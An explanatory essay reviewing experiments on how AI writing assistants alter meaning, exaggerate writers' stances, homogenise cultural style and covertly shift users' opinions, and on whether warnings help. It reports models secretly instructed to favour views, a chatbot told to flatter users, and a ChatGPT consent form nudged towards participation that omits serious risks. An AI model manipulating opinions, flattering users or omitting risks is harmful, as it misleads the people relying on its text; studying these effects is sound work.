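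Even a perfect detector could not show how much of the judgement was the reviewer's. A reviewer who asks a model to write up her own notes may produce the same kind of text as one who never opens the paper. Emi argues that reviewers must be handing the judgement to the model as well as the writing, because the average score would otherwise be the same with and without AI. But different people wrote the two sets of reviews, and those who rely on a model may already be more lenient or less expert. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that many reviewers who use AI keep some control over the score. They may lower the rating the model proposes, ask it to be more critical, or use it only to expand a criticism they have already formed.

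### How content can survive while meaning changes

A much larger study seems to contradict the claim that models alter meaning. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. They concluded that models preserve the core content of what they rewrite but make its style more uniform. They used nearly 780,000 of the texts to analyse how writing on the web changed over time, and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite about 10,000 others.

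To measure uniformity, Sourati and colleagues scored the complexity of each text's writing and calculated the variance of the scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean. They had language models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts, all older than ChatGPT, with neutral instructions such as to rephrase the text or correct its syntax and grammar. Where the reduction was statistically significant, rewriting reduced the variance by 21 to 50 per cent, which means the typical distance from the mean fell by roughly 11 to 29 per cent. There were exceptions, such as when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of research abstracts and the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

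To compare content, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each original and its rewritten version. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and it was above 0.95 in 87 per cent of cases. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, takes this to mean that the models largely maintained the original meaning.

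The results differ partly because the tasks did. Sourati and colleagues asked models to polish text. The models in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also had to respond to an expert's criticisms, expand on ideas, or write most of an essay from its opening paragraph, which all require adding content. The results are most similar where the tasks are most similar, since correcting grammar without the expert's comments barely changed the essays. The type of text also matters. A story about a man strapped to a chair is still about that after a rewrite, but an opinion piece can lose its opinion even if its subject stays the same.

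Sourati and colleagues measured how close each text stayed to its original, while the map of student essays shows whether many texts moved in the same direction. If two embeddings have length 1 and a similarity of 0.95, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 0.32. If a model moves 100 essays this far in random directions, the movements mostly cancel out and the average position of the essays shifts by about 0.32 ÷ √100, or 0.03. If every essay moves in the same direction, the average shifts by the full 0.32, yet the similarity scores are identical. A model can therefore shift a whole body of text in one direction even when each rewritten version scores well for preserving content.

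A text can also keep its content but give a different impression of its writer. Sourati and colleagues trained software to infer writers' characteristics from their texts, using writers who had completed questionnaires about themselves. After a model rewrote the texts, the software's score on a common measure of accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 on average. For age group, it fell from 0.35 to 0.26, compared with 0.24 for random guessing.

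The errors were systematic. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the software more often judged their authors to be older, male, less outgoing and more concerned with morality, and it labelled some Republicans' texts as written by Democrats. Human readers may form different impressions of AI-assisted writers than the software did.

### A consent form written by a chatbot

A model can also write the text that someone else relies on when deciding whether to consent. TU Braunschweig's *New paper*, a university announcement, describes a 2026 case study in the journal *Research Ethics* that used the first trial of a cancer drug in people. The researchers had ChatGPT-5 write three versions of the consent information. They made a standard request for one, required strict neutrality in another, and asked for a subtle nudge towards taking part in the third.

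The nudging version emphasised the close monitoring that participants would receive, the reversibility of effects and the value of contributing to science. It left out serious risks that the other two versions disclosed, including bleeding and QT prolongation, a change in the heart's electrical activity that can lead to a dangerous rhythm. A patient who read only this version would get a slanted tone and would also miss a fact she needed, such as the risk of bleeding. TU Braunschweig therefore understates the problem when it presents this as a demonstration of how much can change "without changing a single fact". On Millum and Bromwich's account, the patient's consent would be invalid if the researchers knew of the risk and withheld it.

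The model nudged because someone told it to, and its standard version disclosed the risks, so the case is not evidence that models slant consent forms without being told to. It is also a single exploratory study of three texts, and it did not test the wording's effect on patients' decisions. But models can omit information without such an instruction. A review in *NEJM AI*, summarised by the MRCT Center, lists omissions among the main ways models fail when helping with consent forms. The review adds that hospitals might use models anyway because existing forms are long and too difficult for most participants to read.

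The person consenting is usually a writer who can check the model's draft against what she meant to say, but a patient reading a consent form has no original to compare it with, so she cannot notice a missing risk by reading more carefully. The researchers propose safeguards including making neutrality the default, banning instructions aimed at recruitment, and having ethics committees document the instructions and the resulting texts.

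### Whether the writer would have objected

Comparing texts can show that an edit changed something, but not whether the writer would have minded. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* defines the ideal as the text a person would have produced with enough time and effort. By that standard, any large departure from a student's own revision is a failure. But people often ask for help because they want something they could not have written themselves. A student with a weak argument might be delighted by an edit that made her essay very different from her own revision.

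The students who wrote about self-driving cars never saw how the models changed their writing, and neither did the people whose stories and abstracts Sourati and colleagues used. To find out whether the student would accept the edited sentence about drawbacks and benefits as her own, somebody would have to show it to her and ask. She might be appalled, or she might read it quickly, think it sounded better than her version, and accept it without noticing that it now meant the opposite.

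## Experiments on writers who approve text that misrepresents them

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to write a text, edit a model's version of it as much as they liked, and say which they preferred. Separate readers, who did not know AI was involved, then described the writer of each text. This tests approval directly because it compares the text writers accepted with the impression that text gave of them.

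### What the writers accepted

In the main study, which ran in June and July 2025, each writer received three political propositions from a pool of 100 (for example, that the UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccination for all eligible citizens). She rated her agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph. Depending on the condition, the model received her rating alone, her reasons, or her paragraph with an instruction to "improve" or "rewrite" it. The researchers asked her to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected her opinion.

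Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63.0 per cent of 4,503 cases and preferred their own in 15.7 per cent. Choosing the AI paragraph saved them no work, because they had already written their own. In 52.1 per cent of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, they said they did so because it reflected their opinion better.

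*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) suggests how people reach such judgements. Nineteen participants wrote about social media with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, then watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions in interviews. Many accepted suggestions that they agreed with or that at least didn't contradict their views. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because "they weren't wrong". Participants felt in control throughout because they could change the text later. Some rejected suggestions as too negative or unlike their own experience.

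Text passes more easily when writers ask whether they disagree with it than when they ask whether it says what they think, as strongly as they think it. For example, a writer who mildly supports a policy may find nothing to disagree with in a paragraph that supports it firmly.

### What the readers saw

The 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs on 29 dimensions, with about ten readers for each paragraph. The main analysis used the AI paragraphs after writers had edited them and excluded any that writers liked less than their own. Readers' impressions from the AI paragraphs still differed from those from the writers' own paragraphs on all 29 dimensions. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted writers seemed 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry.

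The researchers also asked the writers to rate, from 0 to 100, how acceptable they would find various effects of this kind. The writers welcomed only some of the effects found in the readers' ratings.

| Effect of AI assistance | Change in readers' ratings | Acceptability to writers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing seems more informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Writing seems clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| Writing seems more relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
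| Writer seems more politically extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

AI assistance also changed who writers appeared to be, though they disliked the idea. The odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high with AI. For example, if 70 per cent of readers thought so from a writer's own text, about 90 per cent would think so from the AI-assisted text. Readers also judged writers who used AI to be richer, better educated and slightly more likely to be white.

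When a model changes readers' impression of a writer, it might be correcting a clumsy paragraph that misrepresented her. Röttger and colleagues checked this by comparing readers' impressions with writers' descriptions of themselves, and found that AI made the impressions less accurate. Yet the most common reason writers gave for approving the AI text was that it reflected them better. Both can be true of the same paragraph, since it may give a writer's reasons more fully than her own draft did but make her sound surer of them than she is.

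She would have trouble detecting this shift from one paragraph. Readers' ratings of confidence had a standard deviation of 24.1 points for human text and 20.5 for AI-assisted text, so a shift of 7.8 points is about a third of the usual spread. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen rating of an AI-assisted paragraph would be higher than one of a human paragraph only about 60 per cent of the time. Because the shift is only a tendency, careful reading protects her from it no better than it does from a slight preference for "reform".

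The fall in the standard deviation also means that writers seemed more alike with AI. AI raised perceived confidence most for writers whose own text seemed least confident, by 18.3 points at the tenth percentile compared with 2.6 at the ninetieth. Part of that difference is regression to the mean, because a paragraph that ten readers happen to rate unusually low will tend to look worse than any replacement. But regression to the mean would not narrow the overall spread.

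All three models distorted impressions by similar amounts, averaging between 8.6 and 8.8 points across the 20 dimensions with a 100-point scale. The writer's input made more difference. The distortion averaged 10.5 points when the model had only her rating, 10.2 when it had her reasons, 6.0 when it improved her full paragraph, and 4.8 when it rewrote that paragraph. A writer can therefore reduce the distortion, but not eliminate it, by drafting the text herself first.

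### Warnings that had no detectable effect

A second study, with 669 new writers, tested whether writers accepted these paragraphs because they hadn't been told how AI changes the opinions they express. Some saw a pop-up warning that they had to acknowledge before editing and again before choosing. One version named two unwelcome effects: AI tends to make a writer's political opinion seem more extreme and the writer seem less open to changing their mind. Another named two welcome effects, greater clarity and relevance, and a third named all four. None of the warnings reliably changed how often writers edited the AI text (23.1 per cent without a warning) or preferred it (57.8 per cent without a warning).

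Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers approve text that misrepresents them. Writers may instead know that AI distorts their views and accept this to get clearer prose, which would look a lot like informed consent.

But the warning described a general tendency, so a writer couldn't tell from it whether her own paragraph made her seem more extreme, by how much, or which words were responsible. She could believe the warning, reread the paragraph, find nothing extreme in it, and reasonably decide that she was an exception. The reasons writers gave in the first study fit this explanation better than the idea that they knowingly traded accuracy for clarity, because someone making that trade would not usually say she chose the text because it reflected her opinion better. Those writers had seen no warning, however, so their reasons can't establish what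 the warned writers were thinking.

The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect. The warning about unwelcome effects went to 154 writers and 170 saw none, which makes 462 and 510 decisions. The smallest change in the editing rate that such a comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is:

2.8 × √[0.23 × 0.77 × (1/462 + 1/510)] ≈ 0.076

The study would probably have missed an increase in editing from 23 to 28 per cent caused by the warning. For preference, the smallest change it could detect is about 9 percentage points. Both figures are optimistic because the calculations treat three decisions by the same person as independent.

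An experiment could distinguish the two interpretations by telling each writer, before she chose a paragraph, how readers had rated her from each version. For example, a writer who placed herself at 60 might learn that readers placed her at 62 from her own paragraph and at 75 from the AI one. A comparison group would see only the general warning. If both groups preferred the AI paragraph equally often, writers would seem to knowingly accept being misrepresented. If preference for it fell sharply among writers who saw their own results, the general warning left out information that writers needed.

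A third group should also receive an alternative paragraph that readers had placed close to 60. Some writers who know about the exaggeration may want to correct it but not know how, just as Nisbett and Wilson's students could not tell which passages of a novel had affected them. If such a writer keeps the original paragraph, that is weak evidence that she accepts its effects.

The experiment would be expensive because each paragraph would need many readers. If readers' ratings of a single paragraph have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two ten-reader averages has a standard error of about 9, twice the average shift in extremity. With 100 readers for each paragraph, the standard error would fall to about 3. The researchers could save money by including only writers whose two paragraphs differed a lot, but the result would then apply only to large distortions.

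### A more faithful text that fewer writers preferred

The third study, with 769 new writers and 2,543 readers, tested whether the exaggeration could be removed at its source. The models worked only from the writers' reasons, because the polarising effect had been strongest there in the first study. With no intervention, AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme.

As the simplest remedy, the researchers added 113 words to the prompt, telling the model that AI tends to make people's stances look more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should not distort the writer's stance. The effect fell to 6.2 points, a reduction small enough to be due to chance. A user who types "don't exaggerate my views" probably can't expect a much larger reduction.

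In the other remedy, called reranking, the model wrote ten candidate paragraphs and software chose among them. The researchers trained two predictors on the ratings from the first study. One predicted where readers of each candidate would place its writer on the 100-point scale of agreement. The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict where readers of her own paragraph would have placed her. The software picked the candidate whose predicted extremity, measured as distance from the midpoint of the scale, was closest to that of her own paragraph. It penalised exaggeration about one and a half times as heavily as understatement, because more writers had objected to exaggeration.

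Reranking cut the polarising distortion by 54.6 per cent, to 3.4 points. It also reduced the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own, from 58.9 per cent to 48.8 per cent.

The likely reason is that when the software made writers seem less extreme, it also weakened impressions they wanted to give. Reranking cut AI's boost to apparent confidence by 27.3 per cent, to clarity by 26.9 per cent and to apparent knowledge by 16.7 per cent. Readers who found a writer more extreme also tended to find her more confident (a correlation of 0.60), clearer (0.52) and more knowledgeable (0.28). The more strongly an impression correlated with extremity, the more reranking reduced AI's boost to it.

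When an edit changes "The policy may cost more than it saves, though it is too early to be sure" to "The policy will cost more than it saves," the sentence becomes shorter and clearer. The writer seems surer of her view, but also more firmly opposed to the policy. Removing the hedges causes all of these changes, so a writer who approves the edit for its clarity also approves a more extreme claim.

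The link can probably be broken. The software chose among ten candidates from one model by stance alone, so it did not favour moderate paragraphs that were also clear. A good human editor can write a sentence that is both moderate and clear, such as "I am mildly against this policy, for two reasons". But nobody has yet shown that training a system for both clarity and faithfulness would restore the lost preference.

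A company that trains its models on what users prefer has a reason to keep the exaggeration. Röttger and colleagues think the distortions most likely arose from this kind of training, because raters may favour answers that sound confident, well informed and upbeat. The company could point out that its users chose the text, but the writers in this study did not know that one version was more faithful than another. Their preferences show that they valued something in the less faithful version, but do not show that they would have accepted its exaggeration if they had known about it.

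### What distortion does to readers

The last two studies, in June 2026, measured how readers behave towards AI-assisted writers. They used 400 pairs of paragraphs from the first study, each with a writer's own text and the same writer's AI-assisted text. AI had changed readers' impressions a great deal in half the pairs and very little in the other half.

In the fourth study, 802 readers played a trust game. Each received 20p per round and decided how much to send to a paragraph's author. The researchers told them that the amount would triple and that the author could return some of it, so sending more was a sign of trust. On average, readers sent 1.56p more to AI-assisted authors. The difference was 0.58p where AI had distorted impressions little and 2.49p where it had distorted them a lot.

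In the fifth study, 7,996 readers gave their views on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved their views 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human-written ones did. This advantage was 2.87 points for the highly distorted texts and undetectable for the others.

These results don't show that readers trust people for seeming extreme. The researchers measured distortion as the average change across 20 dimensions, and informativeness and clarity were among those that changed most. A "highly distorted" paragraph may therefore be mainly a much better-written one. AI also changed impressions most where the writer's own text was weak, so the weak human paragraphs in those pairs may explain part of the gap.

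For consent, the cause matters less than who is affected. A reader who sends 2.49p more, or changes her mind about a policy, is responding to an impression that the writer's own words would not have given her. The writer's approval does not cover that effect on the reader. The writer also gains trust and influence from the distortion, so she has a reason to tolerate it whether or not it represents her accurately.

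### More neutral or more extreme

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that people who used a chatbot heavily wrote more neutral essays, which appears to contradict the finding that AI makes people seem more extreme. The experiments differed in several ways that could each affect the result.

| | *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* | Röttger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer "Does money lead to happiness?" | Give an opinion on a specific political proposition |
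| What the model received | Whatever the user typed | The writer's rating, reasons or full paragraph |
| Models | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3, ChatGPT-4o |
| Measure | GPT-4o sorted essays into for, against or neutral | Human readers rated the writer on a 100-point scale |
| Comparison | Heavy users with different people who wrote alone | Each writer's AI-assisted text with her own |

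The most plausible explanation is that the writers gave the model different inputs. The political writers always gave it a position to argue. A person writing about money and happiness could type in just the question, which left the model with no position to argue except a balanced one. One participant asked the chatbot how money leads to happiness, and its answer began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted". "It depends" is also a more natural response to that question than to a proposal to mandate vaccinations.

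In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a position on each of 112 debate topics, ranging from "agree strongly" through "neutral" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote an argument for the position, and a fresh copy of the same model judged which position the argument expressed. All nine models turned moderate positions into strong ones more often than the reverse. With GPT-5.4, which is newer than any model in the UK experiments, about 82 per cent of moderate positions came out as strong ones on the same side. Positions for or against almost never came out as neutral, and neutral positions stayed neutral about 70 per cent of the time.

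Those figures probably overstate what people would see, because the model that read the arguments also exaggerated how strong their positions were. Nine human annotators read GPT-5.4's arguments on one proposition, that people should abandon the use of AI. Most of them recognised mild disagreement in arguments that the model had read as strong disagreement. But when GPT-5.4 had to agree mildly with the proposition, the majority of annotators judged that each of its 20 arguments disagreed. A writer who asked for help with that view could have received a case against it. Instructions to check the argument against the intended position helped only a little, but combining such an instruction with more reasoning before answering raised the share of positions that survived from 59 to 78 per cent for GPT-5.4.

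Because the original findings used different measures, both could be true of the same people. Suppose ten writers each start 20 points from the midpoint of the scale. With AI, nine move out to 27 points and one moves to the midpoint. The average distance rises by 4.3 points, so the group looks more extreme. The number of neutral texts also rises from none to one, and a judge who sorts texts into for, against and neutral would report only that change. The heavy users' neutrality may also partly reflect who they were, since they were not randomly assigned to heavy use.

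No experiment has yet varied only whether the model receives a position while keeping the topic, models and readers the same. If receiving a position does turn out to be the cause, a single warning about extremity would mislead some users. A user who had typed in only a question might tone down an essay that was already blander than her opinion. An accurate notice would have to be conditional, perhaps saying that the tool tends to strengthen a view the user states and to avoid taking a side if she states none. That is still short enough to read, and the software could show only the half that applies, because it has the user's request. The provider would first have to test the tool on each kind of request separately, because an average across both might show no slant.

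### Indian writers and American style

The writers in the UK experiments were paid crowdworkers with nothing to lose if a stranger misjudged their politics. A candidate for office would probably edit more carefully. All of the writers wrote about political opinions, where readers look for a stance, and the models date from 2025. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the exaggeration persisted in later models, but they do not cover letters, job applications or writers outside the UK.

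*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for leave. Some of them received short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

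AI suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, raising the average cosine similarity between them from 0.48 to 0.54. To find out which group's writing had changed more, the researchers compared each group's AI-assisted texts with the other group's unaided ones. Indian writing moved closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing moved closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12, both small effects. Indian participants also took more of their text from the model (53 per cent, against 42 per cent for Americans), which may account for some of the difference.

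AI changed more than the writers' choice of topics. The emails to the boss mention no festivals or dishes, yet software trained to identify a writer's nationality from them was right 82.9 per cent of the time when people wrote without AI and 60.0 per cent when they wrote with it. Guessing between the two nationalities would be right about half the time. A grammar checker found no significant fall in Indian writers' errors, so AI was not simply correcting their English.

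The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most Indian participants ignored these suggestions. Three of the 36 who had suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 who didn't, but this difference could easily be chance. Christmas was hardly more popular among those who had suggestions than among those who didn't.

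The suggestions seem to have had more effect on how people described their own choices. One participant without AI wrote about worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, who used AI, wrote about lights, sweets, new clothes, gifts and "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Different people wrote these essays, so the model may not have caused every difference between them. But Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern in essays on biryani, where "rich flavors and spices" replaced regional recipes. Nothing in the second Diwali essay is false, so its writer could have agreed with every phrase without noticing that it didn't mention the goddess.

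## Experiments on changed opinions and the effect of warnings

Someone who accepts a model's wording may adopt the opinion it conveys. Researchers have tested this by secretly setting writing assistants to favor one opinion and then surveying the people who used them. They have also tested whether warnings protect people, which matters for consent because disclosure in practice is often just a short warning.

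### Autocomplete with a planted opinion

The design comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, in which 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions told the model to explain either why social media is good or why it is bad. According to Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), people with an assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same view. The researchers call this "latent persuasion" because the model makes some views easier to express than others without anyone composing a persuasive message.

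When a participant argued strongly against the opinion GPT-3 had been told to support, its suggestions began to shift toward her view. To prevent this, the software inserted a second hidden instruction just before her latest sentence. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, so its suggestions would probably oppose a writer's firm view less strongly.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to political topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, and another received suggestions of about 24 words from a version of GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing without suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey that hid the question about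 testing among unrelated ones.

Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people who had used the autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. An average difference of half a point could mean that half the group moved one point, or that one person in eight moved from one end of the scale to the other.

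The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the autocomplete, so new information alone cannot explain the shift. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that opinions shifted partly because people worked the biased views into their own writing. But people saw the list before the essay, while the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote, and this repetition could account for some of the difference.

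About 30 per cent of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, yet their opinions were also closer to the model's. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups, because these people selected themselves. But people who reject every suggestion probably include many who already disagreed with the model, which would make the shift look smaller than it was.

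For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 generated the suggestions. If someone began an answer on the death penalty with "In my view", the suggested continuation might be that it violates the American constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people who saw suggestions again moved towards the position in those suggestions, while the opinions of people who wrote alone did not.

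About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. That wording combines two judgements, so someone who found the suggestions sensible but one-sided had no good way to answer. Most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

Some participants in the second experiment learned about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted any less. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped".

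The experiment may have been too small to detect a partial benefit, however. Suppose that the 1,097 people formed four equal groups (no AI, AI without a warning, a warning before and an explanation after), and that individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of one point. The smallest difference between two groups that the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting is:

2.8 × √(2 ÷ 274) ≈ 0.24 points

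That is about half of a half-point shift, so the researchers could easily have missed a one-third reduction in influence from a warning. Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the warnings had not made "any dent", which suggests that the measured benefit was close to zero, but with groups of this size, a warning that really helped could still have produced that result.

Participants took the survey soon after writing, so neither experiment shows how long the shift lasts or whether months of daily use would make it larger.

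### How suggestions get ahead of a writer's own ideas

Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations for the shift, but the experiments cannot distinguish between them. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written because inconsistency makes them uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). They may infer what they think from what they have written, much as a reader would (self-perception). Or the model's arguments may come to mind more easily when they answer the survey (biased scanning).

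Bhat and colleagues' interviews and writing logs suggest how a model's arguments could come to dominate a writer's thinking. In the classical account of writing, a person searches her memory for something to say, puts it into words and then judges the result. With autocomplete, she starts by judging a suggestion, which appears about two seconds after she stops typing, often while she is still thinking. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one participant said. A writer who agrees with the suggestion then draws on her own experience to support a point that came from the model.

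Rejecting a suggestion does not necessarily remove its influence. One participant disliked an assistant's praise of social media and wrote rebuttals, and so wrote about the topics it had raised. Another denied being influenced because they had rejected some suggestions. Writers can choose which suggestions enter their text by rejecting others, but they can't choose which ones they see. Two participants came to trust the assistant so much that they began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end.

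Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a writer would mention it by 3.97, and the odds that she would write about it in her own words by 1.65. If 20 per cent of writers would have done each without seeing a suggestion, about 50 per cent would mention the topic after seeing one, and about 29 per cent would write about it in their own words.

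Part of this link must come from the writer's influence on the suggestions, because the model continues whatever the writer has begun, so someone already writing about addiction will see suggestions about addiction. Random assignment provides better evidence of the assistant's influence on the writer. People assigned the critical assistant wrote more about harms such as addiction and bullying, while people assigned the favourable one wrote more about benefits such as global connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

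If this account is right, it would explain why warnings do little for people using autocomplete. Even if a writer knows her assistant is biased and rejects its argument about cruel punishment, she can't recover the argument she would have thought of during those two seconds.

### Labels on a flattering chatbot

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy.

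One group saw no label. A second saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot was AI and not human. A third group's banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong. The fourth group's banner added that this behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The label saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two warnings about flattery lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. People who saw them also rated the chatbot as less objective and were less inclined to use it again, but they felt just as understood and cared for. The warnings did not reliably change how right people thought they had been, or whether they intended to apologise or make amends.

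The paper's title states a firmer conclusion than these results support. Before the experiment, the researchers chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter, and planned to call a label ineffective only if the results ruled out a benefit that large. With the fullest warning, people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02, so a benefit large enough to matter remains possible. The results do rule out a benefit that large for the same warning's effect on making amends. Trust in the chatbot's performance fell by only 0.11, so the warnings' effects on trust and on influence may differ less than they appear to.

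Every participant also talked to the flattering chatbot. No group used an ordinary one for comparison, so the experiment cannot show how much influence a label could have removed.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the labels did not change. They also point out that people often accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

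### Warnings that reduced persuasion

Warnings have worked better when a chatbot openly argues with people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed either housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's initial view, or took a random side if that view was near the middle. Some people first read a four-sentence warning that models make honest mistakes, that someone can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

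The warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48 per cent (confidence interval 37 to 60 per cent), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, some people were also told which side the model would take. This made no detectable difference, but the comparison was imprecise. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the one that named the model's side reduced it by 3.5, each with a margin of error of more than 3 points.

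Trust in generative AI as a whole did not detectably fall. The labels on the flattering chatbot had roughly the opposite effect. They lowered trust but did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence. The two studies measured trust differently, but together they suggest that a fall in trust is a poor sign of whether a warning protected users.

A warning that helps people resist a model can be a disadvantage when the model is correcting them. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), GPT-4.1, instructed to remain truthful, tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of a belief that conflicts with the consensus among academic economists, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, among people who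 had read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed and had seen a photograph of OpenAI's head with a politician from that party. These people also wrote more and argued back more.

| Study | What the model did | What the warning said | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Suggested one-sided text as people wrote | The assistant is biased | No detectable reduction |
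| Ibrahim and colleagues | Took the user's side in a personal conflict | It may agree with you when you are wrong | No reliable reduction |
| Orchinik and Rand | Argued about politics | Models can be prompted to persuade and may be one-sided | 48 per cent lower |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Argued against an economic belief | ChatGPT is biased against your party | 28 per cent lower |

The warnings worked when the model disagreed with people, but failed or only partly worked when it helped them write or agreed with them. People in an argument know which claims to be wary of and can answer them, while someone finishing a sentence with the model's help may not realise there is anything to resist.

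This is only one possible explanation, since the experiments also used different models, warnings and measures. Researchers could test it by giving all participants the same warning about the same biased model, then randomly assigning half to debate the model and half to write with its suggestions.

### Training, feedback and drafting first

All these warnings take only seconds to read. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), people instead played the part of a language model in training. They predicted tokens, imitated sample answers and chose between responses to earn a reward. A chatbot then asked them for a charitable donation, tried to get money for no particular cause, or steered them towards a "featured" hotel. Among 274 participants, the odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42 per cent lower than for people who had watched a video about the history of AI. The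 estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 4 to 65 per cent.

This gives some support to critics who think users need to understand how models work. But the tutorial also showed people examples of manipulation and had them produce persuasive messages, so learning about persuasion, rather than about how models are trained, may have protected them.

More specific information can also lead writers to use less of a model's text. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) adapted Agarwal and colleagues' experiment for 149 people in India and the United States. Some participants saw how the AI had answered 15 questions about its values on subjects such as trust and religion. Those who began writing straight after seeing these answers took 24 per cent of their text from the model, compared with 36 per cent for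 people who saw nothing. Two other versions, including one that compared the AI's values with the participant's own, made no statistically significant difference. Writers who use less of a model's text may still be swayed by its views, since opinions about standardised testing moved even among people who accepted none of the suggestions.

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built an editor that shows writers how similar their text is to the model's as they type. The editor seemed to make people more aware of how much they were reusing, but only four people tried it.

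Better evidence supports thinking before using the model. In *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people came up with arguments to support health claims. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half had to write down at least three ideas of their own first. Those who began alone produced more ideas, their ideas were less similar to the model's, and they felt more autonomous. Naaman told Science News that he also writes down his thoughts before turning to AI, so that he knows the initial idea is his.

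Writing a draft before seeing suggestions fits Bhat and colleagues' account, because a writer who has already searched her memory has something to compare with a suggestion. They recommend that tools show suggestions at the cursor only when the writer's direction is clear, and put anything that might change her topic or opinion in a sidebar.

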